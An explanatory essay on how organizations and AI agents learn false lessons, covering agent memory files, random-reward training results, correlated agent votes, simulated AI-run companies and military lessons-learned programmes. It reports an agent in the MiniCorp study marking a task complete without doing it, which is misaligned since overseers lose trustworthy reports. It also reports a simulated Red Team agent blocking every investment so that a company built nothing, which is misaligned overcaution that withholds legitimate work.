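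Even without memory, the best of three identical series on 180 tasks from one website beat the worst by 4.4 percentage points. With ReasoningBank, the gap grew to 7.8 points. Across 12 groups of tasks and two memory systems, the spread between series was larger with memory in 17 of 24 comparisons.

This evidence is suggestive but not strong. If memory had no effect on the spread, 17 or more increases in 24 independent comparisons would occur about 3% of the time. But these comparisons were not independent, because both memory systems were compared with the same three series without memory. When those three happened to agree closely, both systems would look erratic by comparison.

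The order of the tasks mattered more. Easier tasks tend to come first in the WebArena benchmark's usual order, and in that order ReasoningBank raised the success rate by an average of 1.5 points, a gain small enough to be due to chance. When Ye and colleagues shuffled the tasks, the success rate with ReasoningBank was 4.5 points lower than without memory. An organization can't usually arrange for easy problems to arrive first, so a benchmark in that order may make a memory system look more useful than it is.

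Some of the notes gave plausible advice that the agents could not follow, such as fetching data through an API (a direct connection between programs) when the agents could only use a browser. The model that wrote the notes had no information about this limit. Giving it more information about the environment and the tasks recovered 31% of the loss from shuffling, and the researchers could not explain the rest.

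Such variation also makes it easy to adopt a useless change. On those 180 tasks, the success rate of the agent without memory had a standard deviation of about two points from one series to the next. If a developer ran the agent through the tasks once before a change that did nothing and once after it, the new version would look at least two points better about a quarter of the time. Nakayashiki notes that *Scale and Selection* (Wei, Tan and Wang, 2026) found that software that automatically revises the setup around an agent can adopt a revision because of one lucky run.

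### False beliefs in an agent's own notes

Researchers can test whether a note is harmful by deleting it and running the agent again. *Is this machine playing?* reports such a test on the agents that spent thirty hours on a simulated island. Two of these 13 agents later built towers only four blocks high, lower than any built by agents with no experience. One of the two was the agent whose notes favoured throwing blocks. The researchers erased every mention of this belief and compared the edited agent with the original over five one-hour runs of each task. The edited agent built significantly taller towers.

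The notes did more good than harm. Eight of the 13 experienced agents built more than two towers of five blocks in an hour, compared with two of the 13 beginners. Deleting every note about a useful technique also removed the skill. After one agent lost its notes on making extra blocks, it built an average of two towers instead of six. Wiping the whole memory would therefore have destroyed more true lessons than false ones.

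The agents sometimes reached false conclusions by comparing things that weren't comparable. One decided that a ring flew farther than other objects because its shape was more aerodynamic, although the simulation didn't model aerodynamics.

The agents also corrected some of their mistakes. One had recorded that a rock could not be placed on the ground, but later tried again at a higher spot and succeeded. Another checked its record of 50 juggling catches, found the times were too short for real catches, and cancelled the record. These corrections depended on the agent choosing to retry or recheck something it had written down. Retrying was easy on the island, where the objects went back to their starting places every hour, but an organization cannot easily repeat a merger to check what it learned. The agents also rarely deleted anything, so an old error could stay in the file.

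#### When an agent copies its own errors

A false note can multiply if the agent uses it to answer a question and then saves the answer as a new record. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway*, studied a store to which an agent can add records but from which it cannot remove any. At each step, the agent retrieves several records, answers a question and saves its answer. Suppose the store holds n records, a share f of them are false, and the next answer will be false with probability g. The expected change in the false share is then

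(g − f) / (n + 1)

If six of ten stored records are false and the agent adds a new answer that has a 70% chance of being false, the expected share of false records rises from 60% to 60.9%. If the new answer has only a 50% chance of being false, the expected share falls to 59.1%. The store gets worse whenever the agent's rate of false answers is higher than the share of false records already in the store.

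Models became more likely to copy an error as they retrieved more records containing it, so their record stores tended either to become mostly true or to fill up with errors. Chen and colleagues started 220 runs with stores in which 90% of the records were false. Only 3.6% of the runs ended between these extremes, compared with about 21% if the outcomes had been spread evenly. The first few steps usually determined which way a store went, so the timing of verified information mattered more than the amount.

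One obvious safeguard, having the software accept only answers that agreed with the existing records, made matters worse. Most of those records were already false, so the rule protected them, and the stores became about 99% false with every model. Labels showing where a record came from helped only if they were related to whether the record was true.

Chen and colleagues planted the original errors, so their experiment shows how errors persist but doesn't measure how often luck creates them. The results also depend on how the software selects records. In the main tests, it drew records at random. When the researchers had it rank records by similarity to the question instead, the share of runs in which errors took over changed by 50 percentage points.

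When all the retrieved records agreed on a false answer, models copied it 71% of the time if their prior knowledge of the fact was weakest and 41% of the time if it was strongest. An organization's own raids or mergers are probably closer to the weakest case, because a model's general training would contain little about them.

### Rewards that get credit for someone else's work

Developers can test a reward's effect on a model by replacing it with a meaningless one, though they can't delete a single lesson from the model's weights as they could delete a sentence from a text. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) tested a meaningless reward in *Spurious Rewards*, using Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a version of Qwen specialized in mathematics. Developers normally reward a model for correct answers, but here a simulated coin toss decided whether each answer earned a reward.

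Before training, the model solved 49.4% of MATH-500, a standard set of math problems. Rewarding correct answers raised its score by 29.1 percentage points, rewarding only certain wrong answers raised it by 24.1, and rewarding answers at random raised it by 21.4. A developer who had tried only the correct rewards would naturally have credited them with the whole gain, although random rewards produced almost three-quarters as much.

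The same random rewards did little for Llama and OLMo models, or made them worse. Shao and colleagues also tested two published training methods that worked well on Qwen models and found that they often did not improve other models. Much of the research on such methods had used Qwen models, so researchers may have credited their methods with improvements that depended on the model.

#### How a random reward can improve a model

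The training method, called GRPO, samples several answers to each problem and compares each answer's reward with the group's average. When rewards are set by coin toss, a correct answer is as likely to score below the average as above it, so on average training neither encourages nor discourages it. This holds even if most of the answers are correct, because most of the penalized answers are then correct too.

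Shao and colleagues attribute the improvement to clipping, a safety limit in GRPO that restricts how far an update can change the probability of each piece of text. If the limit is 20%, an update stops raising a probability of 5% once it reaches 6%, but a probability of 90% never reaches its ceiling, which would be 108%. They argue that over many updates, this difference favours what the model already tends to do.

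Before training with random rewards, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code as part of its reasoning in 65% of its answers, though it could not run the code. These answers were correct more often than the rest. Training with random rewards strengthened this habit, which happened to help, and the share of answers with code rose above 90%.

Shao and colleagues then produced much of the same gain without rewards by making the model begin every answer with "Let's solve this using Python", which raised its score from 49.4% to 64.4%. The same sentence cut one Llama model's score from 36.8% to 15.2%. When they turned clipping off, random rewards no longer helped reliably. Some training runs improved and others got worse by chance.

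#### Competing explanations

Other researchers attribute much of the gain to memory. The test problems may have been in Qwen's original training data. If so, random rewards could make it more likely to recall the answers. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) repeated the experiment and also found that random rewards helped Qwen but not Llama. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this research, Qwen could complete 54.6% of the MATH-500 problems from the first 60% of their text, while a Llama model could complete only 3.8%. On a clean set of problems, only correct rewards gave stable gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) likewise found little or no gain from random rewards on a test that showed no sign of memorization.

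But memorization cannot explain everything. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) reports experiments with training data that its authors believe Qwen had not seen, and concludes that clipped training on random rewards mainly changes how varied a model's answers are. *Checking the Checkers* also describes evidence that clipping is too weak to account for the gain and that stronger models benefit more, including some outside the Qwen family, but it leaves the question open.

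In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) found gains from training with random rewards on newly generated arithmetic problems, which no model could have memorized. They took two versions of one OLMo model, saved at different points in its original training, and trained both on the same stored answers with the same random rewards. With answers from the earlier version, that version gained 0.6 percentage points on average and the later one gained 4.5. With answers from the later version, the earlier one gained 2.9 points and the later one 13.7. Since both versions received the same answers and rewards in each comparison, the difference had to come from the model itself.

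Individual results also varied widely. In one of its 16 runs on the earlier version's answers, the later model rose from 13.5% to 80%, although its average gain was 4.5 points. A developer who saw only that run would attribute a 66.5-point gain to the reward, even though the reward contained no information about which answers were right.

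## How one lesson spreads through an organization of people and AI agents

Most people in an organization act on lessons that someone else learned and passed on through manuals, training or conversation. AI agents read such lessons in shared files. A rule drawn from one lucky raid can therefore become the practice of a thousand soldiers who never heard about the raid. Sharing can also correct mistakes, because other people often notice errors that one person misses. Whether sharing spreads mistakes or corrects them depends largely on how fast members adopt the shared view and whether their errors have a common source.

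### March's model of a shared code

March (1991), in *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning*, simulated an organization of 50 people with a shared "code", the set of official beliefs that it teaches its members. Reality consists of 30 true-or-false questions. On each one, a member starts out believing "true", believing "false" or having no opinion, with equal probability. The code starts with no opinions at all. Two things then happen in every period:

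1. Members learn from the code. Where the code has an answer and a member's belief differs from it, the member adopts the code's answer with probability p₁.
2. The organization revises the code by consulting the members who are right on more questions than the code is. If most of them disagree with the code on a question, it may change to their answer. The chance that it stays the same is (1 − p₂)ᵏ, where k is the number of these members who disagree with the code minus the number who agree.

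Suppose seven members have more accurate beliefs than the code, and on one question five of them disagree with it and two agree, so k is 5 − 2 = 3. If p₂ is 0.5, the code has a 12.5% (0.5³) chance of staying the same and an 87.5% chance of changing.

Nobody in the model tests a belief against reality. The code improves because the members with the most correct beliefs shape it, but they also pass on their false beliefs. An army's best-informed officers might know more than its manual about weather, vehicles and radios, but most of them might also wrongly believe that the back gate is always safest. The next manual would probably recommend the back gate along with the good advice.

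Eventually every member agrees with the code on every question, and learning stops whether or not the answers are right. March ran each version 80 times and found that organizations ended up knowing more when their members adopted the code's beliefs slowly, because the code can improve only by learning from people who disagree with it. Suppose 20 members hold a correct belief that the code contradicts, and the code stays the same for two periods. If p₁ is 0.1, about 16 of them will still hold the belief. If p₁ is 0.9, there is an 82% chance that none of them will.

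Fast adoption helps each member at first, since the code is right more often than the average person, but it hurts the organization later. In March's simulations, the organization learned most when it revised the code quickly and its members adopted the code slowly. A mixture of fast and slow learners also did better than a uniform group with the same average speed. But until everyone agreed, the fast learners got most of the benefit from the slow learners' contributions, so no one has a personal reason to learn slowly.

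Newcomers are another source of disagreement. They know less on average than the people they replace, but less of what they know is already in the organization's code. Moderate turnover improved the code when members adopted it quickly and made it worse when they adopted it slowly. Turnover mattered most when the world was changing. When each correct answer had a 2% chance of flipping in every period, an organization with fixed membership gained knowledge for a while and then lost it, until its code was no better than chance. Replacing about a tenth of the members each period prevented this.

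March's organization identifies its best-informed members without error, which real organizations cannot do. They usually go by results, and the people with the best results may only have been lucky. If such people rewrite the manual, it will probably end up with more false beliefs than March's code did.

### When the members are AI agents

Agents that share a memory file adopt its lessons about as fast as possible. A sentence that someone adds in the morning can affect every agent by noon. Nakayashiki's experiment showed that agents sometimes ignore a note, but p₁ can still be close to 1.

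Yahoo already has a code of this kind. *Knowledge Activation* (Bakal, 2026) describes 87 "skills", packages of instructions about the company's procedures, tools and rules that agents read as they work. In an anonymous survey, 67 engineers reported saving an average of 2.6 hours a week. This is a good reason to share skills, since an agent that doesn't know a company's conventions guesses at them and needs repeated correction. However, the survey measured engineers' opinions of the system, not whether the instructions were right. Armed forces are also building shared stores of lessons, such as the US Army's VICTOR platform.

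Agents that run on the same model have the same weights, so they are likely to draw similar conclusions from the same report even without a shared file. Replacing one copy with another also provides none of the benefit of turnover. March warned that recruits who already resemble the organizational code add little to it. He did not study AI agents, but his model suggests using several different AI models, or keeping some agents and people away from the shared file for a time.

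### How many observers a hundred agents amount to

A manager who asks 100 agents whether the back gate is better may get 100 identical answers. How much they are worth depends on r, the correlation between the agents' errors. It is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if the agents always go wrong together. If each answer has variance v, the average of n answers has variance (v / n) × (1 + (n − 1)r). The average of independent answers would have variance v / n, so the correlated answers are as informative as a smaller number of independent ones:

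effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

With 100 agents and a correlation of 0.5, the formula gives 100 / 50.5, or about two. Statisticians have long used it for surveys of people who live or work together. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) applies it to AI agents' answers after a debate.

| Correlation between errors | 10 agents count as | 100 agents count as | Upper limit, however many agents |
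|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | none |
| 0.01 | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

However many models vote, they are equivalent to at most 1/r independent votes, where r is the average correlation between them. Measured correlations can be high enough for this limit to matter. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.39 between nine language models acting as judges, which makes them equivalent to 2.2 independent votes. In *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026), five models had a correlation of about 0.52 and were equivalent to 1.6 votes. In *Unanimously Bullish* (2026), three trading signals requested from a language model had a correlation of 0.96 and were equivalent to 1.03 votes. Their majority was right 59.9% of the time, compared with 64.9%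 for three independent signals of the same quality.

A majority vote can be more accurate than the effective number implies, because that number describes the precision of an average. *The Phases of Hierarchy* (2026) considers agents that all copy a single verdict with probability r and otherwise judge independently. If there are 101 agents, each right 60% of the time, and r is 0.5, the effective number is still about two. But when the agents judge independently, their majority is right about 98% of the time, so the group is right 79% of the time overall (0.5 × 0.60 + 0.5 × 0.98). A manager therefore needs to know when the errors coincide as well as how often.

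When a single model answers the same question many times, its errors tend to cluster on particular questions. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) attributes this correlation to some questions being harder than others. As the number of answers grows, the accuracy of a vote among them approaches the share of questions on which the model's most common answer is correct. If a model usually credits the gate for a lucky raid, taking a vote among a hundred of its answers makes that mistake more likely to win than asking once.

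### Sharing records and sharing conclusions

Units give each other new data when they share raw experience, but if they share only their conclusions, they may be passing on the same data repeatedly. Suppose ten units each raid one compound through the back gate, all ten succeed, and each sends its log to headquarters. If the raids were independent, ten successes are about 58 times as likely with a success rate of 90% as with one of 60%, since (0.9/0.6)¹⁰ ≈ 58.

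Suppose only one unit carried out a raid. It wrote "use the back gate", and nine other units repeated the rule in their own reports. Headquarters has ten endorsements but only one raid, and that raid favours the higher rate by 1.5 to 1. If the staff there thought the two rates equally likely beforehand, they should now give the higher rate a 60% chance. If they count the ten endorsements as ten raids, they will give it a 98% chance.

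A reader of full logs can also notice that two of them describe the same night. But ten logs take up far more of a context window, or of an officer's time, than a one-sentence rule does. One compromise is to include in the rule its date, its source and the number of raids it is based on. Even full logs don't prevent shared errors of interpretation, because ten copies of one model will tend to explain the same logs in the same way.

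Sharing conclusions helps when the members have made different mistakes. Suppose each of 11 agents has a 20% chance of independently forming the same false belief, as the island agent did when it decided to throw its blocks. A majority will hold that belief only about 1% of the time. But if they all take their belief from a single note that has a 20% chance of being false, the whole group will be wrong 20% of the time. Voting can work even when fewer than half the agents are right, as long as the others' mistakes differ enough that the right answer is still the most common.

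Agents can also exchange reasons. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* notes that an agent with one correct step can present an argument that the others can check. For similar reasons, *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) favours examining the agents' reasoning over counting their answers. Checking the reasoning works well in mathematics but is harder after a raid, because nobody can check what would have happened at the front gate.

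### What simulated companies learn from their markets

In three experiments from 2026, researchers put language models in charge of simulated companies. The researchers were not trying to count false lessons, so much of what they found is only suggestive, but both they and the companies had several opportunities to draw false lessons.

In *MiniCorp*, Zeng, Dai and colleagues (2026) built an online shop run entirely by AI agents. Each agent has a permanent role, such as supply or advertising, and an agent acting as chief executive accepts or rejects the others' proposals. Another program simulates the customers, search rankings and competitors. The rankings depend partly on past sales, so a new shop attracts few visitors and its early advertising looks like a waste of money.

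The researchers ran the shop twice from the same starting point, for 26 weeks each time. In one run, they told three of the agents to tolerate early advertising losses to learn about the market and build later sales. That shop spent about $1,700 on advertising and made $1,913 in gross profit after advertising costs. The shop without this guidance spent about $50 on advertising and lost $7 on the same measure. It stayed out of advertising when early returns were weak, so it never saw the later returns, much as in the hot stove effect. These figures leave out refunds, inventory write-offs and overheads, and each version ran only once.

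The guidance worked because it suited a new shop in this market. In a separate test of the simulator, each additional dollar of advertising returned only 53 cents within the period measured. If the successful shop concluded from its launch that it should always keep advertising through losses, it could later lose money.

In the guided run, an agent also rewrote a phone charger's title to match phrases that buyers searched for. Weekly sales rose from 91 to 189 at the same price. Zeng and colleagues plausibly credit the new title, but a before-and-after comparison cannot rule out other causes. MiniCorp can restart from a saved state, so researchers could check this by rerunning the same weeks with the old title.

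Zeng and colleagues then tested the shop on ten problems, twice each, and the agents responded correctly in 11 of the 20 runs. Messages between agents sometimes determined the outcome. When the shop had switched off six products that were in stock, the supply agent noticed and told the agent with the authority to restore them, which had the same data but was working on something else. In another case, an agent that was supposed to pause 19 sold-out products sent detailed replies and marked the task complete without pausing any of them, so an organization that learned from its task list would have recorded a success.

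*CEO-BENCH* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026) gave a single agent $1 million to run a software company for 500 simulated days. Each week, the benchmark cleared the agent's context except for its instructions and an editable memory file, but the agent still had access to the company's databases. Each of 16 models ran the company three times, and only three models finished above $1 million even in their best runs. Claude Fable 5 did best, with $12.6 million.

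A simple program with fixed prices and a few rules ended with $15.8 million. Comparing it with the models favours the program, because the researchers tried many settings in the simulator and reported the best one, while each model had only three attempts. The program's result still shows that a company can do well without revising its strategy after every piece of news.

The repeated runs show more directly how a single outcome can mislead. GPT-5.6 Sol finished one run with $11.3 million and went bankrupt around day 190 in the other two. GPT-5.5 had $6.6 million at one point in its best run but finished it with $33,000. A board that saw only the good run, or only the good months, would have been confident and badly mistaken about the agent. Chen and colleagues did not measure how many false beliefs the agents wrote in their memory files.

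### Memory and dissent in a simulated firm

*Frontier Autolab* (Ghosh, 2026) takes a simulated technology company through nine periods from 1990 to 2040. In each period, models playing different departments write proposals, a "Red Team" attacks them, and a board decides what the company should become. A model acting as judge then reports what happened, scores the decision and adds lessons to a shared "Playbook". The judge uses real history for the six periods that start between 1990 and 2020. Later proposals must cite a lesson from the Playbook or argue against one.

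In three of the four runs, most lessons were about technology, markets or buyers, and the company changed its identity at all eight transitions. In the fourth, all 15 lessons were about how to test an idea before investing in it, and the company changed its identity only three times. Ghosh concludes that the Playbook's contents determined the company's character.

But the fourth company also had a different Red Team, the only one that ran separately throughout. This Red Team demanded numerical targets before every investment, and the board always agreed. In fifty simulated years, the company ran small manual trials and never built a product. With only one such company, the experiment cannot separate the effect of the lessons from the effect of the Red Team.

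This company also had the highest average score in the historical periods. The scoring rewarded discipline and penalized hindsight, but it did not measure missed opportunities. Managers who relied on such a score could easily conclude that refusing to build anything was a successful strategy.

Scores also rose over time in all four runs, and were 4.3 to 10 points out of 100 higher in the last three historical periods than in the first three. The Playbook may not explain the rise, because the history was already in the models' training data and the judge tended to find more hindsight in the periods with higher scores. Ghosh therefore could not tell whether the companies had learned anything or the models were recalling who won. A business that tested its agents' memory on old cases could likewise conclude, wrongly, that its software had helped the agents learn.

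The boards also made less use of the models' knowledge than they could have. In all 24 historical periods, the judge scored companies higher for recognizing the coming change than for choosing what to build, by an average of 1.9 points out of 10. In 1996, for example, one company's research department identified search ranking based on clicks, but the board chose an exchange for business documents, which was closer to what the company already had. This resembles a competency trap, although the judge was the same model as the players and knew how history had turned out.

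Dissent is hard to assess from these records. According to the first company's final summary, some dissenters turned out to be right in eight of the nine periods, but the summary did not count those who were wrong. At least one lesson in the Playbook was corrected. A rule to "suspect comfort" became milder after comfortable options that the company had rejected grew into large businesses. The correction was possible because the judge reported what happened to the rejected options.

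By 2040, all four companies had arrived at similar plans to guarantee or insure work done by AI agents. This agreement is weak evidence about the future because three of the runs used the same model and could probably see the first run's files.

### Strategies that nobody tests

*When Artificial Intelligence Does Strategy* (Neshenko and Ryall, 2026) presents a mathematical model of a market in which every company leaves its strategy to an AI agent. Each agent chooses from an enormous list of business models, sees the result of its choice and updates its forecasts. Neshenko and Ryall prove that the agents eventually forecast the results of their own choices almost perfectly, but the agents' beliefs about options they have never tried can stay wrong indefinitely.

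In an example from *When Artificial Intelligence Does Strategy*, two firms can each produce 22.5, 30 or 45 units. Both start at 22.5 and earn about 1,013 each, ignoring random variation in the price. Each firm's agent believes that producing 30 would earn only 778, so it never tries. A firm that produced 30 while its rival stayed at 22.5 would earn 1,125, but if both produced 30, each would earn 900. The false belief therefore keeps both firms' profits higher, at their customers' expense.

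An agent in this position has an excellent forecasting record, so managers cannot tell from that record that its other beliefs are wrong. A manager could restart its learning by adding a new kind of business to the list, but the more the company earns, the less reason anyone has to intervene. The model is directly relevant to how a false belief can last, but because it is a theory, it cannot show how often this happens. It also assumes that people can notice what is missing from the list and that AI agents cannot.

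### Artificial certainty

Managers are even less likely to question an AI system whose output looks certain. Leonardi and Leavell (2026), in *Knowing Enough to Be Dangerous*, call this problem "artificial certainty". They compared two planning organizations in the western United States that used the same AI simulation, UrbanSim, to predict the effects of policies 20 years ahead. The study drew on 110 interviews and more than 72 hours of observation, according to Cambridge Judge Business School's *Why human expertise still matters in the age of AI certainty* (2026).

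Planners at one organization, which the study calls Ocean, emphasized how detailed their data was and showed the public realistic 3D graphics of what "will happen". Their audiences came to treat the simulation as reality and saw little need for the planners. At the other, called Mountain, planners limited the detail, used ordinary charts and presented the software as an aid to their own judgment. Their audiences still saw the future as uncertain and relied on the planners' advice.

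The study only suggests how false lessons might spread, because it concerns forecasts that nobody could yet compare with results. It also covers just two organizations, which may have differed in other ways. But UrbanSim made speculative scenarios look as polished as reliable predictions. A shared memory file can have a similar effect, because a lesson from one raid may appear there as a single sentence, worded as confidently as a lesson from a thousand raids.

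## How armed forces collect lessons and what their records leave out

Armed forces kept shared files of lessons long before anyone built them for AI agents. The US Army has run a formal lessons programme since 1986, and it now collects observations from exercises, experiments and operations. Auditors have found that the American services fail to use much of what they record. The records also tend to lack the facts needed to tell a method that works from one that was lucky. AI tools have begun to answer soldiers' questions from these records, but they can't supply the missing facts.

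### How an observation reaches a manual

The Center for Army Lessons Learned (CALL), at Fort Leavenworth, Kansas, runs the programme under the U.S. Army regulation *Army Lessons Learned Program* (2022). Suppose a sergeant mentions, after the night raid through the back gate, that the guard was asleep. His remark would have to pass through several steps before it could change how other units carry out raids.

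1. Review. The unit holds an after-action review, and someone writes the remark down.
2. Report. The unit includes it in a written after-action report and submits the report.
3. Store. The report enters the Joint Lessons Learned Information System (JLLIS), a database for all the services. CALL maintains the Army's collection there.
4. Analyse. CALL looks for root causes and for trends across many reports, as the Center for Army Lessons Learned describes its work, and publishes the results in handbooks and bulletins.
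5. Resolve. If a problem is too big for one unit to fix, CALL takes it to the Army Lessons Learned Forum, where a working group, a council of colonels and a committee of generals consider it in turn.
6. Teach. CALL passes the lesson to the Army's schools and doctrine writers, who may change a course or a manual.

The sergeant's remark could easily stop at the first step. The U.S. Army (2016) reinforced the requirement for units to submit after-action reports, but a 2018 directive exempted brigades and all units below them from taking part. A brigade has several thousand soldiers, so the exemption covers nearly every unit that would carry out a raid. Headquarters can still order reports on particular exercises or deployments. Otherwise, most major commands need only "encourage" units to report within 90 days, though the command responsible for modernization must require reports on its tests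 and experiments.

Besides taking volunteered observations, CALL sends out teams to collect them and can post analysts to field headquarters. The U.S. Army (2017) put CALL's yearly output at nearly 100 collection events, more than 1,000 answered requests for information and more than 350,000 printed products. Each summer the Army publishes a collection plan for the next fiscal year. Choosing topics in advance makes collectors less likely to pick a unit because its results were striking.

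Published material must protect the identity and performance of individuals and organizations. Units would probably report fewer mistakes without that protection, but it also makes the lessons harder to weigh. If two bulletins recommend the back gate, a reader may be unable to tell whether they describe two raids or the same one.

In NATO's process, an observation becomes a "lesson identified" when analysts have traced it to a cause and matched it with a remedy. It becomes a "lesson learned" only after someone has carried out the remedy and confirmed that it worked. The American term "lessons learned" often covers both stages, so readers can tell little from a database's name about how many of its entries anyone has tested.

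### Whether after-action reviews help

Everything in these databases depends on the quality of the first discussion, and there is good evidence that such discussions improve performance. *Do Team and Individual Debriefs Enhance Performance?* (2013), by Scott Tannenbaum and Christopher Cerasoli, combined 46 samples with 2,136 participants and found that people and teams that held reviews did better than those that didn't by 0.67 standard deviations. If performance follows a normal distribution, the average team with a review would beat about 75% of the teams without one. In a 2021 meta-analysis of 61 studies, Nathanael Keiser and Winfred Arthur found an average effect of 0.79 standard deviations across several measures of training success. The two analyses cover some of the same research, so the second only partly confirms the first.

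What people discuss in a review also affects how much they learn. For *After-Event Reviews* (2005), Shmuel Ellis and Inbar Davidi studied Israeli soldiers doing a series of navigation exercises. After each day of training, some soldiers reviewed only their failures, while others also reviewed their successes. Those who reviewed both improved more. At the start, both groups understood their failures in more detail than their successes, probably because people seldom ask why something went well.

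An organization trying to avoid superstitious learning has a strong reason to review its successes. Nobody investigates a raid that went smoothly, so the review may be the only time anyone mentions that a guard was asleep.

The research doesn't show that reviews produce true explanations of rare events. A soldier who misreads a map finds out when he doesn't reach the next point, and he can try again the following day. Much of the other evidence also comes from training, in which people soon repeat a similar task. A unit that carries out one raid a year could hold an equally thorough discussion, agree that the back gate explained the outcome, and get no further result to correct that explanation. The people in the discussion also know how the raid ended, which exposes them to outcome bias.

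### What auditors have found

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for the US Congress, has examined these programmes several times. *Military Training* (1995), its broadest criticism, found failures at every stage of the programmes and reported that units in all the services kept repeating mistakes described in earlier reports.

- Collection: Marine Corps officials estimated that they received less than half of the after-action reports on major exercises. A large Air Force wing had learned that radar systems were identifying friendly aircraft as hostile, but it didn't send this to its major command.
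- Analysis: Only the Army routinely looked for trends. The other services said their leaders learned of the most important problems through meetings and conferences.
- Use: One Air Force command had more than 4,000 lessons in its database and received about one request a week from its units. Navy staff said they were too busy to search theirs and lacked the skills to do it quickly.
- Follow-up: Regional commanders seldom tested a proposed solution in a later exercise, and the Navy had no requirement to do so.

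Some problems persisted for a decade. Joint Staff officials said that poor training on a system for planning air and sea transport had caused trouble in almost every exercise since the early 1980s. An Air Force report on the operation in Somalia concluded that earlier reports had documented nearly every problem that arose there. The Defense Department generally accepted the findings and attributed many of the problems to limited resources.

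In the most encouraging case, the Army analysed friendly-fire incidents at its main training centre from 1990 to 1993 and drew up a plan to reduce them. Incidents then fell by more than half. GAO praised the use of trend analysis. The plan may well have caused the fall, but the summary doesn't include the number of incidents or a comparison with a centre that had no such plan. If the Army chose this problem because incidents had been unusually frequent, some of the fall would have happened without the plan.

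The 1995 review predates JLLIS, but later audits found similar weaknesses. GAO's *Operational Contract Support*, a 2015 review of how the military learns from hiring contractors during operations, recommended better guidance from the services, training for senior leaders and improvements to JLLIS. GAO also spent two years examining how planners used past lessons, especially lessons on stabilizing countries after a war, and concluded that they did not use them consistently, according to Erwin's *Massive volumes of 'lessons learned' not put to use*. Even units flying versions of the same aircraft had trouble sharing lessons. Washington Technology's *What the F-35 can teach us about not sharing lessons learned* (2018) reports that Marine Corps officials told GAO they passed on lessons about the F-35 fighter by calling colleagues in the other services.

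These audits mostly examine whether the services used their lessons, not whether the lessons were true. A problem that turns up in almost every exercise for ten years is certainly real, but the recommended solution may have been tried once or never. If units applied every entry in the database, they would repeat fewer known mistakes, but they would also adopt the false lessons. GAO's recommendation that the services test their solutions is therefore its most useful one for preventing superstitious learning.

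### What a record needs before anyone can count with it

To estimate how well a method works, an analyst needs to know how often units tried it, including the times it failed. Suppose units raid through the back gate 40 times and succeed 24 times (60%), and through the front gate 20 times and succeed 16 times (80%). If they report only successes, the database will contain 24 reports for the back gate and 16 for the front, and the back gate will look better because units used it more often.

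Partial reporting also distorts the picture. If units report 80% of their successes and 40% of their failures, a method that works half the time will appear to work two-thirds of the time:

(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4) ≈ 0.67

A lessons database may instead overrepresent failures, because lessons programmes exist largely to find problems. An analyst who doesn't know how units decide what to report can't tell whether the failure rate in the database is too high or too low. Collecting more reports won't help if units choose them in the same way.

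The conditions of each attempt matter as much as the number of attempts. In the next example, units report all 200 of their raids, and entering by the front gate works better against both kinds of compound.

| | Front gate | Back gate |
|---|---|---|
| Weakly guarded compounds | 19 of 20 (95%) | 72 of 80 (90%) |
| Strongly guarded compounds | 48 of 80 (60%) | 10 of 20 (50%) |
| All compounds | 67 of 100 (67%) | 82 of 100 (82%) |

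The back gate has the better overall record only because units mostly used it against weakly guarded compounds. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. If the reports leave out how well each compound was guarded, readers will conclude that the wrong gate is better, even from a complete count.

Third, an analyst needs a forecast made before the raid. Suppose the staff gave each of ten raids a 90% chance of success, and six succeeded. If the forecasts had been right and the raids independent, six or fewer successes would occur only about 1.3% of the time, so the staff were almost certainly too optimistic. Without the forecasts, the analyst could learn nothing about the staff's judgment from six successes in ten, because the staff might have expected nine, or might have known that the raids were risky and gone ahead for good reasons.

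Military reports have usually left out at least part of this. In 1995, GAO described a complete after-action report as covering the exercise's objectives and limitations, the main participants, the successes or problems observed, and the recommended actions. An analyst could learn something about the conditions from such a report, but GAO's list doesn't include the odds the staff had given the plan, the options they rejected, or how many times other units had tried the same thing.

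Training centres are more likely to record failures, because observers and electronic instruments follow units through an exercise whether or not they do well. The Army also publishes yearly summaries of its large exercises, such as *FY 25 Mission Command Training Program* (Mower, Sabella and colleagues, 2026), which covers the programme that trains the staffs of divisions and corps. A trend across such exercises is much better evidence than the same number of reports that units chose to send in, although it may not hold against a real enemy.

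### A long record of the wrong result

A long, complete record can still mislead if it counts the wrong thing. Jonathan Schroden's 2026 book *US Counterterrorism Operations in Afghanistan* examines the missions, many at night, in which special operations forces tried to capture or kill insurgent leaders. Its subtitle begins with "Jackpots" and "Dry Holes", military slang for missions that did or didn't find their target, respectively.

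The forces worked through a cycle called F3EAD (find, fix, finish, exploit, analyze, disseminate). They located a person, captured or killed him, studied whatever they found with him and used it to choose the next target. *We Owned the Night, We Lost the War* (Van Horrick, 2026), a review of the book, describes how the cycle created its own incentives, because each strike produced a result that officers could measure, brief to their superiors and get credit for. Other data on the war were unreliable, so people came to trust the number of missions instead.

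The campaign's planners believed that enough strikes in quick succession would make the enemy's network collapse. The campaign built on earlier successes against al-Qaeda in Iraq. According to Van Horrick, Schroden argues that the planners treated a network of people like a physical one, although people reorganize in ways that outsiders can't predict. The planners also paid too little attention to the Afghan society in which the insurgents lived. The Taliban, who were local and could blend in, withstood the strikes better than al-Qaeda's foreign fighters had.

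More missions would not have exposed the mistake. Suppose 700 of 1,000 raids found the man they were looking for. The success rate would be 70%, give or take about three percentage points, a far more precise estimate than a unit could get from three raids. But if the insurgents replaced each leader within a few weeks, the raids would have left the network as strong as before. To find this out, the staff would have needed to compare later violence in districts with and without raids, and to adjust for the fact that commanders probably sent raiders to the more violent districts.

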